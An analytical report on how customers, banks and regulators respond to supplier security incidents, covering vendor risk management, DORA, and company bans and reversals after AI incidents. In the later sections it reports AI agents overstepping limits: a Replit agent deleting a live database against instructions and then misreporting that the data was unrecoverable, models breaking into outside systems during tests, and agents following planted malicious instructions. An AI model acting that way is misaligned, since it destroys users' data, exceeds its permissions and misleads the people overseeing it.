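Unlike in the cases so far, the NotPetya malware left many companies unable to carry on working while they decided what to do. Russian military intelligence released it in June 2017 against Ukrainian organizations, and it spread through multinational companies' Ukrainian subsidiaries to the rest of their networks. Maersk's shipping operations stopped, Merck couldn't fill orders for some vaccines, and hospitals lost access to a Nuance cloud dictation service.

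*Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) identified eight listed companies that the NotPetya malware hit directly and used a database of commercial relationships to find their customers. The sample contained 15,781 firms, including 233 customers of the eight, according to a later presentation by the same researchers. The customers lost an estimated $7.3 billion in profits, about four times the $1.8 billion lost by the eight companies. Nearly all the damage fell on customers with few alternative suppliers. The ratio of profits to assets fell by 2.9 percentage points for customers with one to four suppliers in the same industry as the company that was hit, but did not fall for those with five or more.

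Within six months of the attack, the customers had added 13 to 15 percent more new suppliers in the relevant industry than similar firms had, but they hadn't yet dropped the old ones. In 2018, they ended roughly 15 to 20 percent more relationships in that industry than similar firms did.

The researchers couldn't directly compare how often customers and comparison firms left the suppliers hit by NotPetya, because the comparison firms had never bought from those suppliers. Instead, they recounted the ended relationships without those suppliers, and the difference between customers and comparison firms became too small to distinguish from zero. The extra departures were therefore from the suppliers that NotPetya had hit. Crosignani and colleagues think that customers waited because they wanted a working replacement before they left, and that the disruption had damaged the suppliers' reputation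 for reliability.

Customers with only a few suppliers accounted for most of this response. A firm with many suppliers can drop one more easily, but it has less need to because it can turn to the others if that one fails. Martinez (2026), in *Trade Relationships During and After a Crisis*, found a similar pattern among Colombian importers after floods disrupted the country's roads in 2010 and 2011. The disrupted relationships were less likely to end when the importer had other suppliers that the floods hadn't affected.

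Martinez also found that importers with many disrupted suppliers gradually reduced their supplier networks, and some eventually left the market. News that affects AI products as a whole could have a similar effect, but the comparison is limited because customers might blame a vendor for a breach in a way that importers would not blame a supplier for a flood.

Customers don't always leave a vendor after an outage. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers worldwide. CrowdStrike offered affected customers extra products and more flexible terms, and that autumn it reported keeping about 97 percent of its recurring revenue from existing customers. The outage was an accident, and most customers could repair their machines within days, whereas some companies hit by the NotPetya attack took weeks to recover. The concessions presumably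 helped too, and the retention rate doesn't fully reflect what they cost CrowdStrike.

*Vendor selection in the wake of data breaches* (2024) followed American hospitals over 12 years and found that those that had a breach were more likely than similar hospitals without one to replace the vendor of their electronic medical records. The breached hospitals tended to choose leading vendors and to buy from one supplier instead of several. The effect was short-lived, and it was weaker for hospitals that had a long relationship with their vendor or belonged to a large healthcare system.

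The move toward leading vendors can affect competition. If buyers treat size as a sign of good security, an incident can send business to the biggest vendors even if they are no safer. A hospital that buys everything from one supplier will also find it harder to leave after the next breach.

| Case | Existing relationships | New business |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte email breach, disclosed 2017 | No detectable rise in dismissals at first; less approval from clients in the later study | Fewer new clients, and lower first-year fees |
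| SolarWinds, 2020 | 88% of maintenance contracts renewed in 2021, against more than 90% historically | License revenue down about 26% in the third quarter of 2021, with 11 points due to subscriptions |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Customers left the stricken suppliers, mostly in 2018 | Customers added 13–15% more new suppliers within six months |
| Breaches at hospitals | Hospitals more likely to replace their records vendor | Leading vendors gained customers |

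### What made customers leave

Customers seem to be much less forgiving when a vendor fails at the thing they pay it for. KPMG, another of the four large accounting firms, failed for years to notice that a German client, ComROAD, had invented most of its revenue. The share of clients leaving KPMG then doubled, from 7.7 to 15.7 percent, according to earlier research that Tanyi and Watson review. Deloitte's clients stayed after its email breach, which was embarrassing but didn't show that its audits were wrong.

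The same review describes a case in which one firm's failure also hurt its international rivals. After Chinese regulators investigated a Deloitte client for fictitious revenue, Deloitte lost clients to local accounting firms, and all four large international firms lost market share among companies preparing to list their shares. Buyers apparently saw the failure as a sign of problems at large foreign auditors in general.

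Customers' responses also depend on whether they were harmed directly. The hospitals that changed vendors had suffered breaches themselves, and the firms that left suppliers after NotPetya had lost money. This is a reason to expect a weak response to most publicized AI incidents, since nearly all of a vendor's customers will know of the incident only from the news and will typically have lost nothing.

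Governments can force customers to leave a vendor, regardless of what the customers think. In 2024, the U.S. Commerce Department banned sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky on national security grounds. American businesses had to switch to another product, and many competitors sold one. Their switch is weak evidence of how buyers weigh security when they have a choice.

The effect of concealment on customers is harder to assess. Deloitte kept quiet about its breach for six months, until a newspaper revealed it, yet its existing clients didn't leave in noticeable numbers. This is only one case, and clients who believed Deloitte's assurance that few companies were affected may not have felt deceived. Prospective clients may have been harder to reassure, but the data don't distinguish their reaction to the secrecy from their reaction to the breach.

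### What carries over to AI

The difference between renewals and new sales matters more for AI vendors than it did for SolarWinds, because a fast-growing company depends more on new customers. An AI vendor that starts the year with 1,000 customers, normally keeps 90 percent of them and normally adds 500 would end the year with 1,400. If an incident lowered retention to 88 percent and new sales by 15 percent, it would end with 1,305. Lower new sales would account for 75 of the 95 missing customers. These assumptions are about what happened to SolarWinds if the attack caused the whole unexplained drop in licenses.

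A mature vendor that normally adds only 100 customers a year would lose 35 in the same circumstances, 15 of them through lower new sales. The growing vendor therefore loses nearly three times as many customers from the same buyer reaction, but it still reports a 30 percent increase in customers, while the mature vendor reports a decline. Growth can hide a substantial loss from outsiders, but the vendor's own sales staff would be more likely to notice it, because they hear from prospective customers who ask about the incident and then buy elsewhere.

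Retention misses even more of customers' response when they pay by use. A company that pays for AI by the token can halve its use the day after an incident and restore it three months later, much as the Indian delivery customers returned to digital payments. The vendor's retention rate would not show the drop or the recovery.

The best older comparison for an AI incident depends on what went wrong. When a bug exposes the titles of users' conversations, the product still writes and answers questions as well as before, so the Deloitte breach is probably the best guide. An agent that takes harmful, unauthorized actions is more like an auditor that misses a fraud, because customers pay for an agent to do only what they ask. If the agent also deletes a customer's data or stops the customer's operations, NotPetya becomes the closer comparison. By that reasoning, vendors should lose more business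 when agents misbehave in customers' own systems than when data leaks. The Hugging Face break-in falls in between, since the agents did serious harm but weren't working for a customer.

Buyers of AI may also shift work to another vendor faster than the customers of the companies that NotPetya hit. Many already pay more than one vendor, and a programmer can redirect some kinds of work to another model in an afternoon. But the evidence from Colombia suggests that these buyers have less reason to end their relationship with a vendor, because they can move work away for a while and bring it back. Firms that depend on a single vendor would have more reason to look for another one, but could take much longer to leave.

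After NotPetya, customers started adding suppliers within six months but mostly dropped the old ones the following year. This delay affects how soon anyone can judge the reaction to a recent incident. If AI buyers followed the same timetable after July 2026, they would start signing contracts with rival vendors in the second half of 2026 and cancel existing ones in 2027.

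## How vendor risk management turns incidents into demands on suppliers

Large organizations deal with suppliers that fail through vendor risk management, the standing process of checking suppliers, agreeing contract terms with them, monitoring them and, if necessary, dropping them. This process helps explain why Deloitte and SolarWinds had more trouble winning new customers than keeping old ones. A prospective customer's risk team must approve a vendor before the company can buy anything, so one worried reviewer can hold up a sale, but once a company depends on the vendor, someone has to make the case for leaving.

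The process is easiest to see at banks because their regulators describe it in public. In June 2023, three US agencies jointly issued the *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (Federal Register, 2023). It covers supplier relationships from planning through due diligence, contract negotiation and monitoring to termination (Federal Reserve, *Agencies issue final guidance on third-party risk management*, 2023).

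Suppose the bank whose programmers use a coding agent pays the vendor $600,000 a year. The vendor then announces that an intruder has copied records of customers' coding sessions from a subcontractor that stores the vendor's logs. Some of the records contain source code.

### Intake and ranking

At intake, the employee who wants a product tells the risk team what it is for, what data it will handle and which systems it will reach. The team then ranks the supplier by how much damage it could do, which determines how closely the bank examines the supplier later. A caterer might get a one-page form, while the supplier of the main accounts system gets a full review and a board-level discussion.

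After the announcement, the bank probably starts by freezing new requests for the coding agent. It also looks up the vendor's ranking, which may be out of date. The risk team rated the agent a medium risk two years ago, when it could only suggest code. Programmers have since let it read every code repository and change test systems, and the breach gave someone a reason to notice that access.

Ranking vendors by risk only helps if the bank acts on the ranking. *Third Party Risk Management* (May 2026), by the Consumer Bankers Association and three other trade groups, reports that some banks feel obliged to spend as much effort on low-risk vendors as on critical ones because examiners treat the 2023 guidance as a list of mandatory items. The report draws on a private discussion among banks, technology companies (including Anthropic), and current and former regulators. The trade groups want lighter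 supervision, so they have a reason to stress its failings.

### Questionnaires and certificates

The team then sends the supplier a questionnaire, often with hundreds of questions about passwords, encryption, staff checks and backups. After an incident, the bank can ask much better questions, such as whether the intruder took the bank's code, how long the intruder had access, what the supplier has changed since, and how the supplier can prove it made those changes.

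Buyers also want evidence from someone other than the vendor. In the United States, this is usually a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines a company's security controls. A Type 1 report covers how the controls were designed on a single date, and a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over a period of months. Outside auditors also certify that companies follow international standards, including ISO 27001 for managing information security and ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, for managing the risks of AI.

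The US agencies advise banks to check whether the scope of such a report fits the service they are buying. In the example, the vendor's SOC 2 report was accurate, but the bank rereads it and finds that the auditor left out the controls of the subcontractor whose system failed. Such exclusions are common.

### Whether the evidence predicts breaches

Measurements that anyone can take from outside a company have the best evidence of predicting security incidents. *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (Liu, Sarabi and colleagues, 2015) used 258 such measurements of problems such as badly configured servers and spam from the company's network. Its model identified about 90 percent of the organizations that later had an incident and wrongly flagged about 10 percent of the others. Commercial security ratings use a similar approach.

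Those error rates are less useful than they seem when breaches are rare. If a bank has 1,000 suppliers and 20 of them will have a breach this year, the model would flag 18 of those 20, along with 98 of the other 980. Fewer than one in six flagged suppliers would have a breach. The bank could use the flags to decide which suppliers to examine more closely, but a flag is a poor reason to drop a supplier.

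Certificates are harder to assess. In September 2013, auditors certified that the retailer Target met the payment card industry's security standard. About two months later, thieves began stealing the details of 40 million customers' cards. We can't conclude from one breach that certified companies are no safer on average, but a certificate can even be a bad sign if the issuer checks little. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2011) found that websites carrying a privacy seal from TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it, because dubious sites had the most to gain from looking respectable.

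A SOC 2 audit involves far more checking than those seals did, so I would not expect the same result. The more likely weakness is that so many vendors to large companies now have a SOC 2 report that having one doesn't help a buyer choose among them, though lacking one may still rule a vendor out.

Questionnaires rely on vendors to assess themselves, which is an obvious weakness. The Consumer Bankers Association says banks also send much the same questions to the same vendors and learn little that distinguishes one vendor from another. It proposes a shared form, like the common application that American students send to several colleges. Banks already use AI to read vendors' answers.

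The trade groups attribute some of the paperwork to examiners' incentives. An examiner who demands too many documents faces almost no consequences, but one who misses a serious risk may suffer professionally. As a result, examiners ask for documents that don't exist and miss risks that appear only once a product is in use. A bank's own risk staff have much the same incentives, because if a supplier fails, a complete file at least protects the person who approved it.

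The file has some value because it commits the vendor to written statements about its security. If the coding agent's vendor had written that its subcontractors encrypt all logs, and this subcontractor did not, the bank would negotiate from a much stronger position afterward.

### Contract terms

What the bank can demand after the breach depends largely on what it signed beforehand.

| Contract term | What it gives the buyer after an incident | How it can fall short |
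|---|---|---|
| Notice deadline | Early warning, with an estimate of the damage | The clock may start only when the vendor confirms a breach |
| Audit right | Evidence about the cause and the repair | The vendor may offer its latest audit report instead of access |
| Indemnity | Repayment when other people bring claims against the buyer | It may exclude the likeliest claims |
| Liability cap | Compensation up to a fixed sum | The buyer bears any loss above the cap |
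| Limit on data use | Less of the buyer's data for a thief to find | It is hard to withdraw data that has already trained a model |
| Notice of model changes | Time to test the new version | The vendor may decide which changes are big enough to mention |
| Termination right | A way out without a penalty | The buyer still needs a replacement |

In the example, the vendor had promised to report a breach within 72 hours of learning about it. The subcontractor took three weeks to tell the vendor, so the bank heard about the theft more than three weeks late even though the vendor kept its promise. For this sort of reason, the US agencies suggest that banks consider contract terms on subcontractors, including who is liable for what the subcontractors do.

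Liability caps have the most direct effect on what a vendor spends on security. If a breach costs a bank $5 million and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, or $600,000, the bank bears at least $4.4 million of the loss.

The cap also affects whether the vendor buys better protection. Suppose the vendor has 1,000 customers on these terms, a breach would cost each of them more than the cap, and the chance of a breach is 2 percent a year. The vendor's expected payout is $12 million a year. A security measure that halved the risk for $10 million a year would save the vendor only $6 million in payouts, so the contracts alone don't justify it. With a cap of three years' fees, the same measure would save $18 million and pay for itself.

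If a single bank negotiates the higher cap for itself, it adds only $12,000 a year to what the vendor would save from the security measure. Higher caps therefore push a vendor to invest only if many customers get them. Technical demands spread to other customers more easily. If one large bank makes the vendor encrypt the bank's logs, the vendor will probably encrypt every customer's, because running two systems costs more than running one.

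The US agencies advise banks to compare any cap on the vendor's liability with the loss they might suffer, and to check that an indemnity doesn't oblige the bank to protect the vendor. They also mention requiring the vendor to carry insurance, which gives the bank some assurance that the vendor could pay.

### Why small buyers get standard terms

At the median rate in Ramp's data, a firm with 100 employees pays about $19,600 a year for AI, often split between vendors. A few days of a lawyer's time could use up the vendor's profit on the account. Every special deadline or audit right also creates work later, because someone at the vendor has to remember it in the middle of an emergency. A large model developer therefore has good reason to offer small customers only its standard contract and to negotiate with the few very large customers that provide most of its revenue.

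Even banks often can't get test results, performance data or audit rights from dominant cloud and AI companies, according to the Consumer Bankers Association. The association argues that banks "cannot credibly threaten to take their business elsewhere". That is too strong for AI models, since many firms already pay two developers, but switching is a weak threat if the rival's standard contract is much the same.

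Under the 2023 guidance, a bank that can't get the information it wants may look for other evidence, add its own controls, choose another supplier, or negotiate jointly with other banks within the limits of competition law. It may also decide that the remaining risk is acceptable, which is probably how much of the pressure on vendors disappears. Our bank asks to inspect the subcontractor, and the vendor refuses but promises next year's SOC 2 report. The bank's risk committee then follows the process by signing a memo accepting the risk and telling programmers to keep passwords out of their code, and the vendor doesn't have to change anything.

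### Monitoring, reassessment and exit

Between full reviews, the risk team watches security ratings, news reports and new audit reports. The agencies say monitoring should alert managers to events such as security breaches, data loss and service interruptions. A publicized incident can therefore set off a reassessment months before the next one is due.

The bank may act before it has the result. It can disconnect the agent from its code the same morning and reconnect it later. The trade groups call such measures "circuit breakers", a term that covers the controls, contract rights and backup arrangements that let a bank isolate a failing supplier or switch to another. They argue that a bank with tested circuit breakers manages risk better than one with extensive paperwork and no plan. I find this persuasive, but circuit breakers limit the bank's losses without making the vendor more careful.

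The reassessment produces a list of repairs with deadlines. The bank has the most leverage if its contract is about to expire, because it can make renewal depend on the repairs. If the contract has two years to run, the bank may have to rely on whatever termination rights it negotiated. In the example, the vendor encrypts its logs within 90 days and sends the bank an outside tester's report. The bank restores the agent's access to most repositories, but not to the payments code.

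If the vendor had refused, the bank would have needed a way to end the contract. The agencies suggest agreeing in advance on a reasonable notice period, who pays for the move, and the return or destruction of the bank's data. Even if the bank never uses its exit plan, a vendor that knows the bank is ready to leave has more reason to take its demands seriously.

### JPMorganChase's letter to its suppliers

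A very large customer can also make its demands in public. In April 2025, Patrick Opet, chief information security officer of JPMorganChase, the largest US bank, published *An Open Letter to Third-Party Suppliers*, which urged software providers to give security at least as much priority as launching new products. He wrote it in response to "a number" of incidents at the bank's suppliers since 2022, according to CPOstrategy's *JP Morgan open letter highlights security vulnerabilities of AI procurement* (2025).

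Opet mainly criticized software as a service, which a vendor runs on its own computers and customers use over the internet. According to SC Media UK's *JPMorgan CISO*, Opet complained that vendors rush out features, that thieves can steal and reuse the digital tokens connecting systems, and that vendors depend on suppliers their customers can't see. Because many companies use the same few providers, one attack can reach all of them. Opet wanted "continuous, demonstrable evidence that controls are working effectively" instead of reliance on annual checks, and asked other customers to reject insecure ways of connecting systems.

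*Third-Party Risk Alarm* (Shashoua, 2025) reports that the letter caused a stir at the RSA Conference, a large security industry event, and well beyond it. Some of the enthusiasm came from companies that sell tools for managing supplier risk. Praising a letter is much easier for a customer than rejecting a product, so the reception is weak evidence that other buyers changed what they bought.

JPMorganChase changed its own requirements that December. Its *Supplier Minimum Control Requirements* (2025) told suppliers to keep a software bill of materials, a list of the components in each piece of software. Suppliers also had to employ a dedicated team to watch continuously for threats, inspect traffic leaving their networks, and encrypt all storage media holding the bank's data. They had to assess whether their own subcontractors could recover from a disruption and tell the bank about serious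 weaknesses.

Several of these additions match Opet's complaints, especially the ones about hidden suppliers and continuous monitoring. However, the bank revises these requirements regularly. It published the previous list of changes in March 2025, a month before the letter, and neither the letter nor AI appears in the December list. The bank also relaxed some rules, for example by removing suppliers' explicit duty to notify it about fraud and threat events, although they still had to report incidents that affected its services or data. It kept the annual risk assessment.

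### Rules that oblige banks to act

Banks have less freedom than most companies to choose how seriously to take a supplier's failure. The 2023 guidance is formally only advice, but examiners judge banks against it, and a bank remains responsible for work it hands to a supplier.

Banks also use the guidance in negotiations. According to the Consumer Bankers Association, they show its provisions to reluctant vendors, including AI companies, to prove that they have to ask. For this reason, the banks at the discussion didn't want the agencies to make the guidance shorter and vaguer, even though they complained about how examiners apply it.

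The same agencies already made a similar change on April 17, 2026, when they replaced their guidance on model risk, which covers how banks check the mathematical models they rely on. The new version explicitly excludes generative AI and agents, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. One participant in the trade groups' discussion worried that changes like this could weaken banks' checks on suppliers. The third-party guidance still covers AI vendors, and the OCC said that it and the other two agencies would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI.

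American regulators could also examine some vendors directly under the Bank Service Company Act. The trade groups suggest that banks report vendors that refuse reasonable requests, to help regulators decide which to examine first. But the groups don't recommend relying on the law yet, because regulators have too few examiners and it isn't clear which vendors the law covers.

The European Union has gone further with its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. According to Advisera's *Article 30*, that article of the act requires a written contract that clearly divides rights and duties between the firm and its technology supplier. *DORA time to review your ICT contracts*, by the law firm Travers Smith, lists extra terms for the more demanding contracts, including unrestricted rights of access, inspection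 and audit, cooperation in security tests that imitate real attackers, and a transition period when the contract ends. The Dutch markets regulator, AFM, says firms also need an exit strategy for suppliers that support critical or important functions.

Mandatory contract terms give buyers with little leverage more bargaining power. A small European bank can tell a model developer that it cannot legally sign a contract without audit rights. The developer must grant them or lose the bank's business, and every other financial firm in the EU will ask for the same rights. The effect is close to joint negotiation, which American banks can only attempt voluntarily.

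DORA also gives EU authorities power over suppliers they designate as critical. According to the regulation's text on EUR-Lex, a lead overseer can demand documents, carry out inspections and recommend changes to security or contract terms. The overseer also assesses how promptly the supplier reports incidents and how easily customers can move their data elsewhere. A supplier that obstructs the overseer can face a daily penalty of up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months.

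The maximum penalty would be about half a percent of a year's turnover. Suppliers can be penalized for failing to provide information, accept inspections or report what they have done about recommendations, but not for declining to follow a recommendation. If a supplier declines, national authorities can, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend or end their use of the service. Inspections outside the EU need the supplier's consent. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports risk managers' doubts about how much control the regime would give regulators over American cloud companies.

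Third parties caused a third of the technology failures covered by the first annual DORA report, according to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026). *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on December 2, 2026, indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to come under direct oversight. *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (PYMNTS, 2026) links the idea to banks' growing dependence on AI. The officials signaled an intention, and AI developers do not have to change anything yet.

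### What is different about AI

The usual vendor review depends on the company still using the product it approved, but AI models change too often for that. If a bank tests a model every January and the vendor replaces it every two months, the results apply to the model in use for only two months of the year. The newer versions may be safer, but the bank has no evidence either way. Some developers let customers stay on a version with a fixed release date, which postpones the problem until the developer retires that version.

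Technology managers have begun to recommend testing again whenever a model changes. This advice appeared among warnings from seven of them in November, in *Rein in AI agents and retest when models change, IT leaders warn* (Murphy, 2026). Buyers can follow it only if the vendor announces changes in time. The 2023 guidance suggests that contracts require notice of major changes at a supplier, but its examples are events such as mergers and new subcontractors. JPMorganChase's requirements come closer to covering model changes, since suppliers must notify the bank before any change that materially affects their service to it. A vendor could still argue that a routine model update isn't material. Testing six times a year is also expensive unless the buyer can automate most of it, so small buyers may not do it even if they get the notice.

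AI can also enter a company without passing through intake. When a vendor adds an AI assistant to an email or accounting program, the customer may receive it as an ordinary update to software it approved years ago. The new feature may send data to a model developer that the risk team has never assessed. Opet's letter, quoted in TechRadar's *Largest bank in the world issues stark security warning about technology*, describes a related danger with the example of an AI service that organizes calendars. Even if the service has read-only access to the company's email, an attacker who takes it over can read the email too.

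In such cases the model developer supplies the software company, and the bank has no contract with the developer. Banks told the Consumer Bankers Association that they sometimes face legal obstacles even in asking to see the software company's contract with the developer. They want regulators to hold them responsible only for checking how their direct suppliers manage subcontractors. That limit is reasonable for a small bank, but it means the bank's demands reach the developer only if the software company passes them on. A small software company has little influence over a large developer, though a big one that resells the model to thousands of customers may have more than any of those customers would.

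The most serious gap is that the usual certificates are weak evidence of how an agent will behave. A SOC 2 auditor can check that the vendor limits employees' access to customer data and keeps proper logs, but the bank can't infer from this whether the agent will stay within its instructions. ISO/IEC 42001 is more relevant, but it certifies that a company has a process for managing AI risks, and a company with a good process can still produce a model that misbehaves. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained this certificate. In July 2026 it disclosed that its models had broken into companies' systems during tests, after someone had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet.

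Anthropic's disclosure and the Hugging Face break-in worried security professionals that developers were testing models without adequate controls, according to SC Media UK's *OpenAI-Hugging Face*. A buyer with that concern needs evidence that the vendor can keep an agent inside the systems it is supposed to use. The vendor could describe how it isolates its test environment, let outsiders try to break out of it, and show how quickly staff can shut an agent down. The buyer could also run the agent in a copy of the buyer's own systems, with tempting but forbidden files within reach.

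Such evidence has limits even when the vendor cooperates fully. The trade groups point out that AI models can behave differently from one setting to another, and that a vendor acting in good faith may be unable to explain how its model works in the detail banks expect. A successful test shows only that the agent stayed within bounds under the conditions tested. A test of 1,000 tasks could easily miss a failure that occurs once in 100,000 tasks, but a company that runs 20,000 tasks a day would see that failure about once a week.

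AI developers have encouraged customers to be more demanding. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies published an open letter about the threat of AI-assisted cyberattacks. They told every organization to "raise the security bar for what you buy, build, and deploy", according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*. That advice would also cover products bought from the signatories.

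For now, buyers seem to be putting at least some of that effort into their own defenses. *CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value* (Townsend, 2026) describes security chiefs adding guardrails to agents that have more access than they need. A security chief can order such limits without waiting for a developer to answer a questionnaire or a lawyer to reopen the contract.

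## Company bans, pauses and reversals after AI incidents, 2023 to mid-2026

In the best-documented cases, companies that banned an AI product later returned to it or adopted a very similar one, on terms they could control. Samsung and JPMorganChase barred staff from using ChatGPT in 2023, and both now give most of their employees access to OpenAI's models. Some customers stopped using a supplier for longer, usually when they could easily manage without it.

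### Samsung's three-year ban

In spring 2023, Samsung's chip division found three cases of engineers uploading sensitive information to ChatGPT (Jo, 2023, *Samsung bans AI chatbots after leak*). One employee pasted in confidential source code to get help with a faulty database, and another shared an entire meeting to get minutes (Gordon, 2023, *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots*). OpenAI could use such material to train its models.

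Samsung banned chatbots from company computers, tablets and phones, and warned staff that they could be fired for violations. *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools* (Kim, 2023) reports that Samsung announced the ban to its Device eXperience division, which makes phones and home appliances. The leaks had come from a different division, so Samsung was treating them as a warning about chatbots in general. Within days, Samsung called the ban temporary and promised to build its own tools for translating and summarizing documents.

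Samsung's temporary ban lasted about three years. In April and May 2026, 2,500 employees tried ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Introduces External Generative AI In-House to "Strengthen Global Competitiveness"*. The DX division gave its staff access to all three on June 12, according to Kim (2026) in *Samsung Electronics rolls out external generative AI tools companywide*. Later that month, OpenAI announced in *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) that every Samsung Electronics employee in Korea, and all DX staff worldwide, would get ChatGPT Enterprise and the coding agent Codex. OpenAI called it one of its largest business deployments.

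ChatGPT Enterprise addresses the original problem of data leaks. AI News' *Samsung opens ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex access after AI restrictions* (2026) cites its controls on data, user access and security. But OpenAI launched the product in August 2023, four months after the Samsung leaks, with a promise not to train on customers' data, so better data protection can't explain why Samsung waited almost three more years.

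By 2026 the models were also far more useful, and Samsung had a commercial interest in OpenAI's success. In October 2025 it agreed to work with OpenAI on memory chips for data centers, and its affiliate Samsung SDS now resells ChatGPT Enterprise in Korea. The employee trial tested usability and preferences, although Samsung was also writing security rules for the rollout. The benefits of AI probably grew until they outweighed a risk that Samsung could have reduced much earlier.

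The delay can mislead anyone measuring how buyers respond. A researcher who checked on Samsung a year after the leaks would probably have recorded a lasting ban. Press coverage can also miss reversals, because companies have little reason to announce that staff may use chatbots again. Fortune (2023) reported Apple's restriction of ChatGPT in May 2023, but a later relaxation could easily have gone unreported.

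### Banks that built their own version

JPMorganChase restricted ChatGPT across the firm in February 2023. Retail Banker International lists Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Bank of America, Deutsche Bank and Wells Fargo among the banks that also barred it. JPMorganChase acted before the Samsung leaks and before the bug that exposed ChatGPT users' conversation titles, although the banks' bans are often grouped with Samsung's as reactions to data leaks. A person familiar with JPMorganChase's decision said no specific incident prompted it and that it reflected normal controls on outside software, according to InvestmentNews' *JPMorgan reins in workers' use of ChatGPT* (2023). The industry had good reason to be careful, because American regulators had recently fined a dozen banks more than $2 billion over staff use of unauthorized messaging services.

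Seventeen months later, JPMorgan gave many employees in asset and wealth management its own version of ChatGPT, called LLM Suite. A memo told them to think of it as a research analyst (Wee and Chanjaroen, 2024, *JPMorgan launches ‘research analyst’ chatbot to help staff with writing, new ideas*). LLM Suite had reached more than 60,000 people by August 2024, according to InvestmentNews' *JPMorgan is joining Wall Street’s AI productivity war* (2024). JPMorganChase's *LLM Suite named 2025 “Innovation of the Year” by American Banker* (2025) reports 200,000 users within eight months of its release. CeFPro Connect later reported that 250,000 staff had access and about half of them used it every day.

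FStech's *JPMorgan launches in-house AI chatbot as research analyst* explains that when LLM Suite launched, JPMorgan still barred staff from using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini directly, to keep client data on secure servers. OpenAI nonetheless gained a very large customer. A count of bans would therefore have recorded a loss for OpenAI even though the bank's use of its models, measured in tokens, had increased.

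LLM Suite, which the bank built to protect its data, is a gateway that gives employees access to several companies' models through a single program. It started with OpenAI's models and now includes Anthropic's. The bank can move work from one developer to the other without retraining 250,000 people, which probably makes it a harder customer to keep.

The bank has also continued to engage with AI developers despite its public complaints about its suppliers' security. In May 2026, about a year after its security chief's open letter, its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, shared a stage with Anthropic's chief executive as Anthropic launched agents for large banks (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei shared a stage for the first time*).

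### DeepSeek's app and DeepSeek's models

In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had left a database open to anyone on the internet. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz got in touch.

Bloomberg reported that month that hundreds of companies were trying to block DeepSeek. About 70 percent of customers of the security company Armis had asked for a block, and 52 percent of customers of Netskope, another security company, were already blocking it. The companies' main worry was that the Chinese government could obtain their data, which DeepSeek stored in China. The US Navy had told its personnel to avoid DeepSeek several days before Wiz published its finding about the open database. That finding gave companies another reason to block DeepSeek, but many would have done so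 anyway.

Most companies could also block DeepSeek with little disruption. The app had only just become popular, so few of them depended on it, and they could use ChatGPT or Claude instead.

Less than two years later, Chinese models had spread widely among American companies. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that startups and large companies were adopting Chinese models with downloadable weights, the files that let anyone run a model on their own computers. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) lists the report's examples as Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The companies chose these models because they were cheap, easy to customize and worked well. The chairs called the trend a security risk.

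Companies may have adopted DeepSeek's models because the low price outweighed their security concerns, or because running the models on American machines removed those concerns. Microsoft's behavior suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right. In January 2025 it began offering DeepSeek's R1 model on its own servers through its Azure cloud service. That May, its president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that Microsoft didn't allow its employees to use the DeepSeek app, because their data might go to China and propaganda might influence the answers.

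A company that runs DeepSeek's model itself doesn't have to trust DeepSeek to secure a database. But it could get the same protection by running an American open model, so safer hosting alone doesn't explain why companies chose Chinese ones. Price and quality must have mattered too. At average OpenRouter prices in mid-2025, a company that used a trillion tokens a year would save about $1.6 million by switching from closed models to open ones, enough to pay for considerable extra security. The most plausible explanation is that security teams accepted the Chinese models because they were hosted in the United States, and companies then chose them for the savings.

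Some risks come with the model wherever it runs. In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's downloaded models on its own servers. Agents that used DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely as agents using leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. A company that blocked the app in 2025 and now runs the model in an agent has dealt with the risk of an exposed database but taken on the risk that the agent will follow such instructions.

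The House chairs also warned that removing the models later would take years. That would make a future incident harder to respond to than the one in January 2025, when a company could add the app to a list of blocked websites.

### Replit and Salesloft Drift

Two incidents in the summer of 2025 affected products that customers had already connected to their own data. In July, Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no changes. It then incorrectly reported that he couldn't recover the data.

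Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. Within days the company announced that it would automatically separate customers' development databases from their live ones and was working on a mode in which the agent could only plan and discuss changes. Lemkin kept building applications with Replit. In September, Replit raised $250 million at a $3 billion valuation and said its annualized revenue had grown from $2.8 million to $150 million in less than a year.

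Replit made its product safer after one customer with a large audience complained, and there was no sign of a wave of cancellations. The case is therefore weak evidence that vendors improve safety because customers leave. Fear of losing future customers may still have motivated Replit, which was growing very quickly and depended on new users.

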